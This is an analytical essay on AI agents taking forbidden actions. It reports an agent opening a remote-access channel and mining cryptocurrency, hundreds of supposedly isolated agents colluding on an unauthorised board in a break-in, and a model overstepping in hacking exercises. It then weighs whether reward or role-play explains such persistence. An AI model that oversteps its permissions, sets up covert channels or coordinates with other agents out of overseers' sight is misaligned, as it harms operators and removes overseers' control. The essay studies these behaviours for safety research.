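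According to its developers, the agent opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks. The developers attribute both to reinforcement learning and call them "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use.

The training records are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but much weaker evidence of why it did. The report doesn't compare ROME with the same model before reinforcement learning, which could have shown whether the behaviour was already there. Mining software and instructions for remote access are common on the public internet, so a model could have learned the steps in pretraining and produced them while trying things out. Mining also seems unlikely to have earned a reward on a coding task. In response, the team added training examples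 in which an agent meets a security risk and acts safely.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, describes unrequested action on a much larger scale. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. noze describes METR's account as agents with an impossible task looking for a way out.

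The figure of 700 doesn't represent 700 independent decisions, because once one agent had posted a plan, later agents read it and worked from a different context than they would have had alone. The message board worked like an unplanned addition to the harness that the agents made themselves.

### Persistence or a role?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to persist in this way, because a program that rewards only the outcome gives forbidden routes the same reward as permitted ones. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task that has no permitted solution. In 60 of them it stops and reports this, and in the other four it gets the result by a forbidden route. If the reward is 1 for the result and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.0625. The update then makes each forbidden attempt more probable with a weight of 0.9375, and each honest report less probable with a weight of 0.0625. Over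 many tasks, this could give a model a general habit of looking for another route when it is blocked, and it would keep that habit in any harness.

Another explanation starts from pretraining. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. It can produce text by many kinds of character, and any goals those characters pursue are theirs, not the model's. Andreas's argument from the same year about inferring an author's aims is closely related. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots. In their example, a chatbot playing a guessing game claims to have thought of an object, but may name a different one each time the user regenerates its final answer, because it never chose one and is only playing the part of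 someone who had.

Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that a chatbot with access to tools could cause real harm while role-playing a character who wants to survive. In AISI's July test, the prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a hacking contest. On the role-play view, Mythos 5 may have continued the part of a determined attacker, much as a base model continues a terminal session.

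The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Change | If reward taught persistence | If the model continues a role |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning, same prompt | More overstepping, if rewards ignore how the model got the result | Little change, unless training alters the role the model adopts |
| Same model, different role or instructions | Little change | A large change |
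| Same model, different harness and kind of work | The habit carries over | The behaviour follows the new context |
| A task with no permitted solution | More overstepping | Whatever the character would do |

The effects of instructions in *Propensity Inference* and Opus 4.7's response to clues about permission both favour the role account. Mythos 5 is harder for it to explain, because signs that the exercise was real should have changed what the model did if it had been playing a contestant in a fictional exercise. But one result from Mythos 5 does fit the role account. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from the incident without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The long record of the run had evidently affected how the model interpreted the evidence. A role that strengthened as the run went on would explain this,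 but so would a habit of finding reasons to continue.

Mythos 5 overstepped in AISI's test, in the incident that Anthropic investigated and in Anthropic's re-creation of that incident, so its tendency to overstep carried over from one set-up to another. But all three were hacking exercises in which the model played an attacker, and they can't show whether it would overstep in ordinary office work. The opposite results for Sol and Astra are evidence against a general trait of persistence that appears equally in every setting.

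Anthropic's search through its training data provides the most direct evidence on reinforcement learning. Anthropic looked for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It found examples in its training runs, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, so the tasks don't seem to have rewarded the habit directly. More training on aligned behaviour made it less frequent. Anthropic found no single root cause. The search didn't measure the model's willingness to go out of bounds, so reward could still have strengthened persistence in ways other than through biased reasoning.

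The explanations are also compatible, because training can change both which role a model adopts in response to a prompt and how far it will go in that role. Two models given the same prompt may therefore adopt different roles, so even a large difference between models in one set-up doesn't rule out the role account.

A better test would run copies of one model, saved at several points in its reinforcement learning, with the same tools and tasks. Some prompts would cast the model as an attacker and others would give it no role, and some tasks would have no permitted solution. If overstepping rose from one copy to the next under every prompt, the rewards used in training would be the likely cause. If the earliest copy already overstepped whenever the prompt cast it as an attacker, and later copies did so no more often, the assigned role would explain more. Outside researchers can seldom run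 this experiment on a commercial model because the developer usually keeps earlier copies private.
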